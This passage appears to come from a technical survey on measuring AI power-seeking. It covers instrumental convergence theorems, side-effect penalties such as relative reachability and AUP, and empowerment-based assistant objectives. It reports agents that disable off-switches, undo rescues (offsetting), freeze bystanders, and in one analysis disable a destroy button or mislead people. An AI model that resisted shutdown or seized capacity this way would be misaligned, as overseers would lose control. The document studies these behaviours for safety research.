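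Turner's model can describe such an agent. An assistant that dislikes unauthorised access gets a low reward for having the key at midday, so it keeps its ordinary account. Its reward function is in the minority that the theorem allows for, so the example doesn't refute the theorem. But it shows that a goal isn't improbable just because it is in the minority of possible reward functions.

Thorstad develops this point in a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Someone who can help an old lady across the road or rob her might value the outcomes at 1 and −100. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of reassigning values to the options favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one. This objection seems right. The 3/4 in the office example is a share of reward functions, and it is a probability only if the process that gives the assistant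 its goals is about as likely to produce one assignment of rewards as another.

He also describes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, which would give developers an easy way to make agents switch themselves off. A defender might reply that a sensible agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same. But then the number of states behind a choice is weak evidence of whether an agent would favour it, even when the choice is shutdown, which has only one state. This is the file-format problem again. The evaluator can fix the measure by giving similar states similar rewards, but the theorems treat all states as interchangeable, so further argument is needed to show that they still hold.

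Thorstad adds that Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others. An agent may seek POWER to help people or save whales. He also objects that many of these models leave out moral understanding, which even existing language models seem to have. He told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, and it refused. One reply, from Turner's thesis, is that a system can know what people want without acting on it. What a model says about an imaginary case is also weak evidence of what it would do with real access. A later section considers observed behaviour.

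### Random goals and their limits

Two philosophers have examined what follows about an agent's choices if we know nothing about its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are random and finds that it tends to leave less to chance, to preserve its own desires and to prefer choices that give it more choices later. He finds no tendency to pursue the other goals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. The tendency to keep choices open is close to Turner and colleagues' result, so the two papers agree more than their titles suggest. But according to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

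Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He drops Turner's step-by-step rewards and considers an agent that cares only about final outcomes, with a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance. If one position offers every probability distribution over outcomes that another does, and others too, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. The key has this advantage over the ordinary account at midday. If no two endings are worth exactly the same to the agent and it tosses a coin when indifferent, it takes the key with probability 3/4, the same figure as before. The agent is almost certain to choose the better position only if it improves on the other in every direction, as extra money or computing power might.

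Tarsney leaves open how often random agents would accept a risk to gain power, but we can calculate this for the office. Suppose that an assistant that tries to take the key is caught with probability p, and that being caught ends the day with an outcome worth 0 to it. Suppose also that the four ordinary endings have independent uniform values. The assistant takes the risk if (1 − p) times the better of the two extra endings exceeds the better of the two it already has, which happens with probability (1 − p)²/2.

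| Chance of getting caught | Share of random goals that still favour the key |
|---|---|
| 0, with ties going to a coin toss | 75% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 13% |

A 1% risk removes the majority because half of all goals have no use for the key. A key that opened 98 extra endings instead of two would be useful for 98% of random goals, so the result depends heavily on how many endings the key adds.

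Tarsney also proves that no ranking of every possible situation by power can predict what random agents will tend to prefer. His example compares two positions, using the office's four endings. The first lets the agent rule out one ending of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one ending of its choice to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

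| Agent | Rule out one ending | Favour one ending |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with all endings but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Happy with only one ending | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Independent uniform values, on average | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The easily pleased agent prefers the position that protects it from the worst ending, while the agent that is hard to please prefers the one with a better chance of the best ending. POWER can assign every situation a number only because the evaluator has already decided how likely each kind of agent is. With uniform draws, the two positions get exactly the same score.

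Tarsney's result matters less for an agent with a real chance of *absolute power*, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For almost every goal, absolute power is better than almost any other position, unless gaining it requires large sacrifices or the agent already expects to do well. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where pursuing power is risky and closes off other possibilities. So people who disagree about these theorems may be disagreeing about how much a single AI system could control. Tarsney also notes that power in his sense needn't come at anyone's expense. For example, if everyone in a group accepts whatever pizza anyone proposes, each person has absolute power over the order.

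### Trained models

In his thesis, Turner went well beyond the theorems and predicted that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system a reason to take over the world. He based this partly on the theorems and partly on a scenario in which agents learn during training to value survival and resources because those helped them score well. That scenario is a separate empirical claim. Trained models will seek power more often than the share of reward functions suggests if it's true, and less often if training reliably teaches restraint.

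Later in 2022, Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward in training strengthens whatever computations led to it and need not become the system's goal. This weakens the link between his theorem and trained models, because the theorem is about policies that are optimal for a reward function, and a trained model may not be optimising for its reward at all.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for training mathematically. They assume that a model learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training, and show, under further simplifying assumptions, that it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They count only the goals that training could have produced, which is a better set than all possible goals. But they still need an assumption about which of these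 goals the model is likely to learn, which Thorstad says such arguments have to supply.

### Using the measure without the prediction

None of these objections shows that POWER is a bad measure of what an agent could do. At midday the Holder scores higher than the Worker under any distribution that sometimes makes deleted records or moved funds the best ending. This holds even if the Holder has no interest in using the key and no AI system ever seeks power. Someone can therefore use the score to decide who should have a key without a theory of what agents want.

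To measure power, the distribution over goals should cover those the agent might adopt or that someone might use it to pursue, such as an attacker's goal of deleting the records. It shouldn't represent the evaluator's guess about the agent's goals. In the office example, this rules out the distribution in which only the report outcomes carry reward.

An average over goals can fail to reveal an agent that is very good at one harmful goal. Suppose an assistant deletes the records every day, whatever its reward function is. In the version of POWER that uses the agent's actual policies, it scores 1/2, the same as an assistant with no choice. An evaluator should therefore also report how well the agent could do at each of the few goals that would cause the most harm.

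## Measuring gains and losses of options against a baseline

The measures so far score an agent's position. To score an action, one can compare the options the agent has afterwards with those it would have had under a *baseline*, a default course of events such as doing nothing. Researchers developed these comparisons as penalties for AI agents in training. An agent rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path, and no designer can list everything the agent should leave alone. A general penalty for closing off options might protect things the designer forgot to list.

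An action can swap one option for another, and subtracting one total score from another can miss the change. Suppose an assistant gives up the ability to file the report and gains the ability to delete the records. It can still reach two endings, so its option count stays at 2 and its empowerment at 1 bit. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues make the same point about an agent that replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. The vase breaks at the end of the belt, but the agent's empowerment could stay the same. They therefore compare options one at a time.

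### Losses only, or gains as well

Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each state:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ max(R(s′→x) − R(s→x), 0).

Here s is the agent's current state, s′ is the state it would be in under the baseline, and the sum runs over all n states x. R(s→x) is γ^N if the agent needs N steps to get from s to x, and 0 if it can't reach x. When outcomes are uncertain, R is the average of γ^N under the best policy. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus β times d, where β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because the omelette earns a large reward, but it won't break a vase that it could easily walk around.

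*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces states with goals and counts gains as well as losses. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of extra reward functions, which serve only as test goals. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent can expect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

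penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

In the office, let the baseline be keeping the ordinary account, let the test goals be the four endings, and ignore discounting.

| Ending | Reachable with the account | Reachable with the key | Loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report filed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing filed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Records deleted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Funds moved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
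| Average | | | 0 | 0.5 |

Relative reachability gives taking the key a penalty of 0, and AUP gives it 0.5. If the assistant instead broke the filing software in the morning, it could no longer reach "report filed", and both penalties would be 0.25. Both measures therefore discourage an agent from destroying its options, but only AUP also discourages it from acquiring new ones. (If we tested all seven states of the office, relative reachability would give the key 1/7, but only because the assistant could no longer be at midday with its ordinary account.)

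The 0.5 is an average over the goals. Turner and colleagues instead divide the sum of the changes by the agent's total ability under the baseline, so that the units of the test goals don't matter. In this example, the result is 2/2 = 1. They multiply the result by a strength λ and subtract the product from the task reward.

Turner and colleagues defend penalising an agent for gains in ability as well as losses, using the example of an agent that people are about to switch off. Once off, it can achieve nothing, so hiding in the factory makes it better able to achieve almost any goal than doing nothing would. A penalty on losses alone doesn't count this gain, while a penalty on all changes penalises hiding heavily. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that such a penalty can also discourage the agent from making changes that people want.

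### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason to care about side effects, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent gets an extra reward for being able to do an unknown next task:

r(s) = β D Σ F(i) γ^N_i(s),

where F(i) is the probability of task i, N_i(s) is the number of steps from s to that task's goal, and D is 1 if the current task is over and 1 − γ otherwise.

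On its own, this rewards an agent for acquiring options. If each of the four endings is equally likely to be the next task, and we ignore discounting and the constants, the ordinary account is worth 0.5 and the key is worth 1. It also rewards interference, such as taking food from someone who is about to eat it, because a later task might involve that food.

Krakovna and colleagues fix this by imagining a second agent that starts from the baseline state s′. The first agent gets the reward for a task only once both have reached the goal, so γ^N_i(s) becomes γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′)). In the office, the second agent has only the ordinary account and can't delete records or move funds, so the key is now worth 0.5 too, and the assistant has no reason to take or avoid it. In a deterministic environment, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

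### Choosing the baseline

Using the *starting state* as the baseline is the obvious choice, but it gives an agent a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can reach a state in which the sushi exists. With this baseline, agents under either penalty took the sushi off the belt.

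The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. Now suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall and break, and the agent gets a reward for taking the vase off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

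The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once for the rescue and gains nothing by undoing it. But this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Both research groups therefore used *inaction rollouts*, which simulate doing nothing for some time after both the action and the baseline, then compare the results.

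Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can fail to give an agent a reason to prevent a delayed effect of its own action. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent has to open its front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is what would happen by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but a desirable one. Krakovna and colleagues had favoured the stepwise baseline two years earlier, but because of this problem they went back to comparing with inaction from the start. To prevent undesirable offsetting, they suggest a task reward that continues for as long as the vase is safe. This seems reasonable, but it requires the designer to specify which results should last.

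All of these baselines except the starting state depend on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car does no harm, so the agent gets no penalty for it.

### Gridworld experiments

The early experiments used gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Turner and colleagues used five, each with one tempting side effect, and gave the agent up to 20 steps in each. They designed the off-switch world and took the other four from earlier work. Their test goals assigned random rewards to the states. The agents with lookahead planned nine steps at a time.

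| Agent | Wedging a crate in a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Putting a rescued vase back | Blocking a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| AUP, starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
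| AUP, stepwise, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, stepwise, no lookahead | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, stepwise, with lookahead | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Only the last version passed all five tests. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass them if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains, so the result doesn't show that goals describe options better than states do.

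AUP without lookahead failed the off-switch test because the agent had two steps in which to disable the switch. If it did nothing in the first step, it could still disable the switch in the second, so disabling it immediately seemed to gain the agent very little. With the experiments' γ of 0.996, the penalty calculated for a goal of staying on was 1, whereas a comparison with shutdown would have given 250.

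Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure and reached similar conclusions. They tried several strengths for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. A designer who could already score those preferences would need the penalty less, so the results show what each design can do when tuned well.

In the 2020 experiments, agents that calculated the future-task reward exactly, with a baseline, avoided both side effects and interference. The exact calculation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural network that estimated the reward could handle the puzzle, but the agent using it still caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

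### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of the game's grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread far. Wainwright and Eckersley thought at the time that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

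In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP there with a single test goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, while a neural network learned to summarise each screen as one number. Raising that number became the test goal, and the agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do so from different situations. It then trained on its real task, for 3.9 million steps in most experiments, with a penalty for changing its ability to raise the number. The researchers measured side effects by comparing where the fragile green cells were at the end with where they would have been without the agent.

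| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |

A cruder method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the start, did better than AUP on side effects in the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent trained this way usually wandered and earned no reward. AUP was more practical, though its results varied with the set of worlds, and the researchers tested each agent on the same worlds it had trained in.

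These results are evidence that AUP can reduce damage in a complicated world. They provide little evidence about whether it stops an agent from acquiring capacity, because the score counts disturbed cells. The off-switch gridworld provides the best evidence here on that question.

### Work since 2025

Recent papers have kept the form of the AUP penalty but changed its inputs. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that the original requires working out the best achievable reward for every test goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. They replace the test goals with scores from several evaluators, which can be smaller language models, and raise or lower λ according to how often harm occurs.

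They tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games with labels for unethical acts. In one game, a language-model agent with no penalty had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54.0. With a target violation rate of 10%, the agent had a violation rate of 10.9% and an average reward of 49.0. But the evaluators scored things such as honesty and fairness, so the penalty no longer measured options. It would discourage an assistant from taking the key only if at least one evaluator scored access.

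*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that can't see the full state of the world by averaging the penalty over the agent's beliefs about that state. The penalty is the fourth of five objectives in strict order of priority, below obeying people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, and above the task. Nayebi proves that an agent that follows this order in a one-round game will wait for a person's decision and leave the switch alone. In that game, the penalty compares the state before and after the move and leaves out what the agent could do next. It therefore measures changes in options only if the test goals describe those options, as a goal of having a working off-switch does.

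Tests of language-model agents mostly count effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models on 201 office tasks, and in 15.2% of 2,211 runs the agent did something unauthorised, such as writing to the wrong object. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), coding agents completed over 95% of their tasks on average but did so without unintended harm only 37% of the time. If the Holder's instructions allowed it to take the key, it could pass both kinds of test, because it did nothing harmful with the key.

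### When harm and useful work score the same

The assistant has the key at midday, and the baseline is doing nothing that afternoon. Filing the report and deleting the records both close off "nothing filed". Filing opens "report filed", and deleting opens "records deleted". Relative reachability gives each act a penalty of 0.25 and AUP gives each 0.5, so each measure penalizes the Holder's paperwork as much as the Deleter's damage.

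Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, since people care more about being able to reach some states than others. That doesn't help relative reachability here, because both acts lose the same ending. Changing the test goals to "report exists", "records intact" and "funds in place" works better. Filing then loses nothing, while deleting loses one goal in three. AUP still gives both acts a penalty of 1/3, because filing gains a goal, but the task reward can make up for that.

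The example also makes these penalties look worse than it should, because its endings are permanent. If work continued the next day, deleting the records would rule out every later task that needed them, while filing the report would rule out very little. Turner and colleagues rely on this when they argue that breaking factory equipment hinders many goals, probably including the one the designers intended.

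### Gaining capacity in small steps

The problem with the off-switch can also arise when an agent gains capacity gradually. Suppose an assistant needs ten permissions to delete the records and can collect one per step. With γ at 0.996, each step closer to deletion raises the value of that goal by only about 0.004, so collecting all ten permissions raises it by about 0.04. An action that made an otherwise impossible deletion possible would raise the value by nearly 1. Under the formula, the assistant in effect had the capacity all along, because nothing was stopping it from collecting the permissions.

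Rollouts help if the chance to collect permissions will soon expire. A lower γ also helps. At γ = 0.5, the penalties for the ten steps add up to almost the full penalty for a sudden gain, but Turner and colleagues found that a low γ heavily penalised agents just for moving around. An auditor who isn't training the agent can simply compare its permissions at the end of the month with those it had at the start.

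A key that the assistant can hand back raises a similar problem. The value of any single goal, like POWER, can differ only slightly between two states that can each reach the other in one step. With SafeLife's γ of 0.97, the limit that Turner and colleagues prove is 3% of the largest possible difference. A small penalty makes sense for a crate that the agent can push back into place. But an assistant that could return the key in one step would also receive almost no penalty for taking it, even though it could delete the records before returning it.

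### Which goals, and whose options

The penalty also depends on the test goals. If they cover only "report filed" and "nothing filed", AUP gives the key a penalty of 0. If each goal assigns every ending a random reward between 0 and 1, the average change is 4/5 − 2/3, or about 0.13, which is the gap between the two POWER scores at midday. If the only test goal is one of the four endings, chosen at random, the key's penalty is 0 half the time.

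The usual reply is that the choice of goals matters less in practice, because an action that makes one goal harder to achieve tends to make many others harder too. Five random goals were enough in the gridworlds, and one was enough in SafeLife. But while adding goals had helped in the gridworlds, SafeLife agents did poorly with four or eight, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. The reply is also more convincing for losses than for gains. Breaking a machine hinders most goals that involve the factory, but gaining a key to the company's funds matters only for goals that involve moving them.

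*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the further problem that AUP and future tasks protect the agent's own options and not those of the people it affects. Changing the goals doesn't fix this. Protecting one often protects the other, since a broken vase is broken for everyone. But if the assistant cancels the office manager's access to the records and keeps its own, it can still reach every ending it could before, so relative reachability and AUP both give a penalty of 0. Goal-attainment power, covered in the next section, also uses many possible goals but measures how well a person could achieve them.

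## Measuring the power people keep when an AI acts for them

When the office manager loses her access to the records, an auditor can find the loss only by measuring what she can still do. Such losses may also be too small to notice one at a time. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, people hand over control in many steps that each look harmless. Checking the manager's options every month could reveal a decline that reviewing each decision separately would miss.

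### Empowerment as an assistant's aim

Much of the early work on people's empowerment aimed to build helpful machines rather than audit them. An assistant that infers what a person wants can get it wrong and work toward the wrong result. If it tries to increase her empowerment instead, it doesn't have to guess her goal.

In *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed an alternative to the laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction, which tell robots to protect people, obey them and protect themselves. A robot would instead keep three quantities high: the person's empowerment, the robot's own empowerment, and the person's influence over the robot. None of these requires the robot to understand a word such as "harm".

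Yuqing Du and colleagues turned the idea into a training method in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020) by adding a term for the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward. Channel capacity took too much computation, so they used the diversity of the final states the person could reach. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues used a similar substitute in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2022), where an assistant tries to preserve another agent's choices. The assistant only has to observe the other agent's states, not its actions. Both substitutes take less computation, but diverse states show control only if the person decides which one occurs. For example, the broken computer from the first section produces four different endings, but its user has no control over them.

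In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues made the method practical in larger environments. They trained a neural network to distinguish states that followed a person's action from states taken from elsewhere in the data. The more the person's actions affect what happens, the better the network can do this, so its scores estimate her influence, and the assistant learns to increase that estimate. In tests with simulated people, the method outperformed earlier ones in a grid of movable obstacles and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

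Evan Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that help programmers in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). They used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of code written by people was. They then trained the assistant to complete the predictable stretches and stop where the next choice was hard to predict. A programmer loses little influence when the assistant writes a line that almost anyone would have written next, and she gets control back when there is a real decision to make.

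In a study, 18 people preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted its suggestions 31% more often. With a simulated programmer working on hard problems, it raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a conventionally fine-tuned assistant. These results show that the assistant was useful, but they are weaker evidence that it preserved people's power, since a programmer may also like and accept suggestions that take decisions away from her.

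### When helping one person costs another

Each of these assistants served one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant isn't trying to help. Their example is a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for her colleagues to organise their own work.

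Yang and colleagues tested this on five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each took the shortest path to a goal square, and a new goal appeared elsewhere when they reached it. The user started in a cramped position next to boxes, so the assistant could help. The assistant trained for 1.25 million steps, either to raise the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead or to serve the user's inferred goal. Its reward did not depend on the bystander. They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been under an assistant that acted at random.

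They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

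A more capable assistant wasn't always worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user, so it has less need to get in anyone's way. The difference between the two training aims was statistically significant only in the last two rows.

In the layouts where the bystander lost the most, one assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stayed in it. A third left the bystander shut in a corner because freeing it did nothing for the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever it moved near the user.

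In the corner example, leaving the box where it is counts as a loss only because the baseline is an assistant acting at random, which will sometimes move the box by accident. Compared with an assistant that does nothing, there would be no loss. The rates also count any loss, however small, and a rate of 43% means that the bystander did at least as well as with a random assistant in the other 57% of layouts.

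The estimates are also cruder than the definition. Effective empowerment should be calculated from the policies everyone actually follows, but the algorithm tries each of a person's possible first moves equally often, then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random. So the assistant's learned policy affects the score only through the positions it has already created. Yang and colleagues think this also explains the 27% in the last row, because an assistant gains less from freezing the bystander if the bystander is assumed to move at random.

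One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In a separate set of 110 layouts, the original assistant disempowered the bystander in 106. With the summed reward, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Another drawback is that the sum stays the same when a powerful user gains one bit of empowerment and a bystander loses the only bit they had.

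### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, objected that empowerment has no clear connection to what people want to achieve, so they built a measure around goals instead. A goal is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in, and the measure covers many possible goals without assuming which one the person has.

Heitzig and Potham first ask how well a person would do at a goal g if she pursued it. They require her *capability* in state s, C(s, g), to depend only on how likely the possible courses of events are. It must be 0 if she can't reach the goal and 1 if the goal already holds. Until the goal holds, it must depend only on her capability in the states that could come next. Several formulas meet these conditions, and they chose the simplest, the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay.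 They calculate this probability from a model of how the person would really behave, including her mistakes, and of what the assistant and everyone else would do.

They then combine capabilities across goals, using further axioms that narrow the formula step by step.

1. The names of the goals don't matter, greater capability for any goal means more power, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher. Power must then be a function of a sum, with one term for each goal.
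2. Adding a goal she can't reach changes nothing, so a capability of 0 contributes 0 to the sum.
3. Reliability counts. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so chances of 0.2 and 0.8 are better than 0.4 and 0.6.
4. If every goal takes longer by the same factor, situations keep their ranking. Each term must then be C raised to a power ζ, and the third axiom makes ζ greater than 1.
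5. If a person takes part in two unrelated situations at once, her powers add up. Capabilities multiply in that case, so the measure has to be a logarithm.

The result is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

A person who can achieve any one of k goals with certainty scores log₂ k bits, which equals her empowerment. The two measures differ when results are uncertain. Suppose the office manager has no access of her own and asks the assistant at midday for one of the four endings. The table uses ζ = 2 and no discounting.

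| How the assistant responds | Her goal-attainment power | Her empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, which does what its account allows | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Holder, which does whatever she asks | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Holder, which obeys half the time and otherwise returns an error | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Holder that always files, or Deleter that always deletes | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Holder that picks an ending at random | −2 bits | 0 bits |

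In the third row, she has four options that each work half the time. The error message doesn't count as a goal because nobody wants it. Each option contributes (1/2)² = 1/4, so the sum is 1 and her goal-attainment power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Her empowerment is 1 bit, the same as with the Worker's two certain options. With ζ = 1, her goal-attainment power would also be 1 bit. Roughly, ζ = 2 deducts one bit for each bit of uncertainty that remains about the result after she has chosen.

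Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry. Someone who controls k outcomes completely scores log₂ k, and someone facing k outcomes that chance alone decides scores −log₂ k. This is a matter of taste, because the manager has no more say with the Deleter than with an assistant that acts at random, yet the last row is 2 bits lower. (The full definition requires every state to belong to some goal, which keeps scores from going below 0. The table leaves that rule out, as Heitzig and Potham do when they compare their measure with empowerment.)

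In the second row, the key that gives the assistant more capacity also gives the manager more power, but only while the assistant obeys her. If it stops obeying and always files the report, its capacity is still 2 bits, but her power drops to 0. The score also doesn't depend on whom the report or the deletion would favour. The Holder that always files and the Deleter leave her with the same power, because each achieves exactly one of the four goals, which the formula treats as equal.

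A high score can also hide dependence on the assistant. She scores 2 bits if she has her own access to everything, and she still scores 2 bits if the assistant cancels that access but obeys her perfectly. Heitzig and Potham suggest assuming some chance that the assistant stops working. If that chance is 10%, and a failure leaves nothing filed, her score without her own access drops to about 1.78 bits.

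### People who make mistakes

Empowerment assumes that a person could make perfect use of every option. Goal-attainment power can allow for mistakes, for example by assuming that she is nine times as likely to pick the menu item she wants as any one of the others.

| Items on the menu | Chance she gets the one she wants | Goal-attainment power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.70 bits | 1 bit |
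| 8 | 56% | 1.34 bits | 3 bits |
| 50 | 16% | 0.27 bits | 5.64 bits |

She does best with eight items. An assistant maximising her empowerment would keep adding items, and she would hardly ever get what she wanted.

When people make mistakes, it can also be worthwhile for the assistant to ask for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the assistant obeys at once, her capability is 0.89 for each of two goals. If it asks her to confirm, and starts again when her answers differ, her capability is 0.96. Asking her to confirm a second time would lower it slightly.

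For groups, they replace the sum of people's powers with

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I),

where the sum runs over people and ξ, which is greater than 0, sets how much inequality matters. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1 bit, while one person with 4 bits and another with none give about −0.09. A plain sum would be 4 in both cases. Under this formula, no gain to one other person with 1 bit could make up for taking someone's last bit. A larger ξ extends this protection against gains to larger groups. A scheduling assistant using the formula would have much less reason to shut a colleague out for the manager's benefit.

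An assistant that followed the formula could still do harm. Heitzig and Potham analyse one that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Under most settings, it would leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently end the help it gives. If people relied on it heavily enough, or paused it often enough, it would disable the pause button as well. They also expect that it might mislead people about one another's behaviour when the false beliefs helped those people achieve more, or that it might gain more power for itself than it gives to people. Their argument rests on small mathematical models, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

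### From attaining goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through a third, *goal revelation*. It is the mutual information between a person's goal, G, and the course of events, ξ. It tells us how much an observer who watches what happens could learn about which goal she was pursuing. They prove that

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ empowerment,

where I(A → ξ) is the directed information from her actual actions to events, and B is a minimum calculated from her goal-attainment power.

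An observer can guess a person's goal from what she achieved. If she usually gets what she wants, the guess is usually right, so events must carry information about her goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates errors in guessing to the uncertainty that remains, turns this into a number. For N equally likely goals that exclude one another,

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^I(s)/N,

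where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If e is no better than random guessing, B is 0. The second inequality holds because her goal can affect the world only through what she does. The third holds because empowerment is the maximum over all the ways she could behave, and her actual behaviour is one of them.

None of these inequalities holds in reverse. In the first counterexample, a person has three steps and four goals, each to enter a particular room. She also has a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. The assistant can either let the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches.

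| | Switches work | Rooms open |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matter | flip one of 7 switches or wait, at each of 3 steps | enter one of 4 rooms at step 1, 2 or 3, or never |
| Possible courses of events | 8³ = 512 | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goals she can attain | none | all four |

An assistant maximising her empowerment would block the rooms. These figures count whole sequences of events, but counting only final states gives 6 bits and 2.32 bits, which leads to the same choice. More switches or more time would widen the gap. The designer could avoid the problem by measuring only which room she is in, but that requires some idea of what she might want. The main attraction of empowerment was that it didn't need one.

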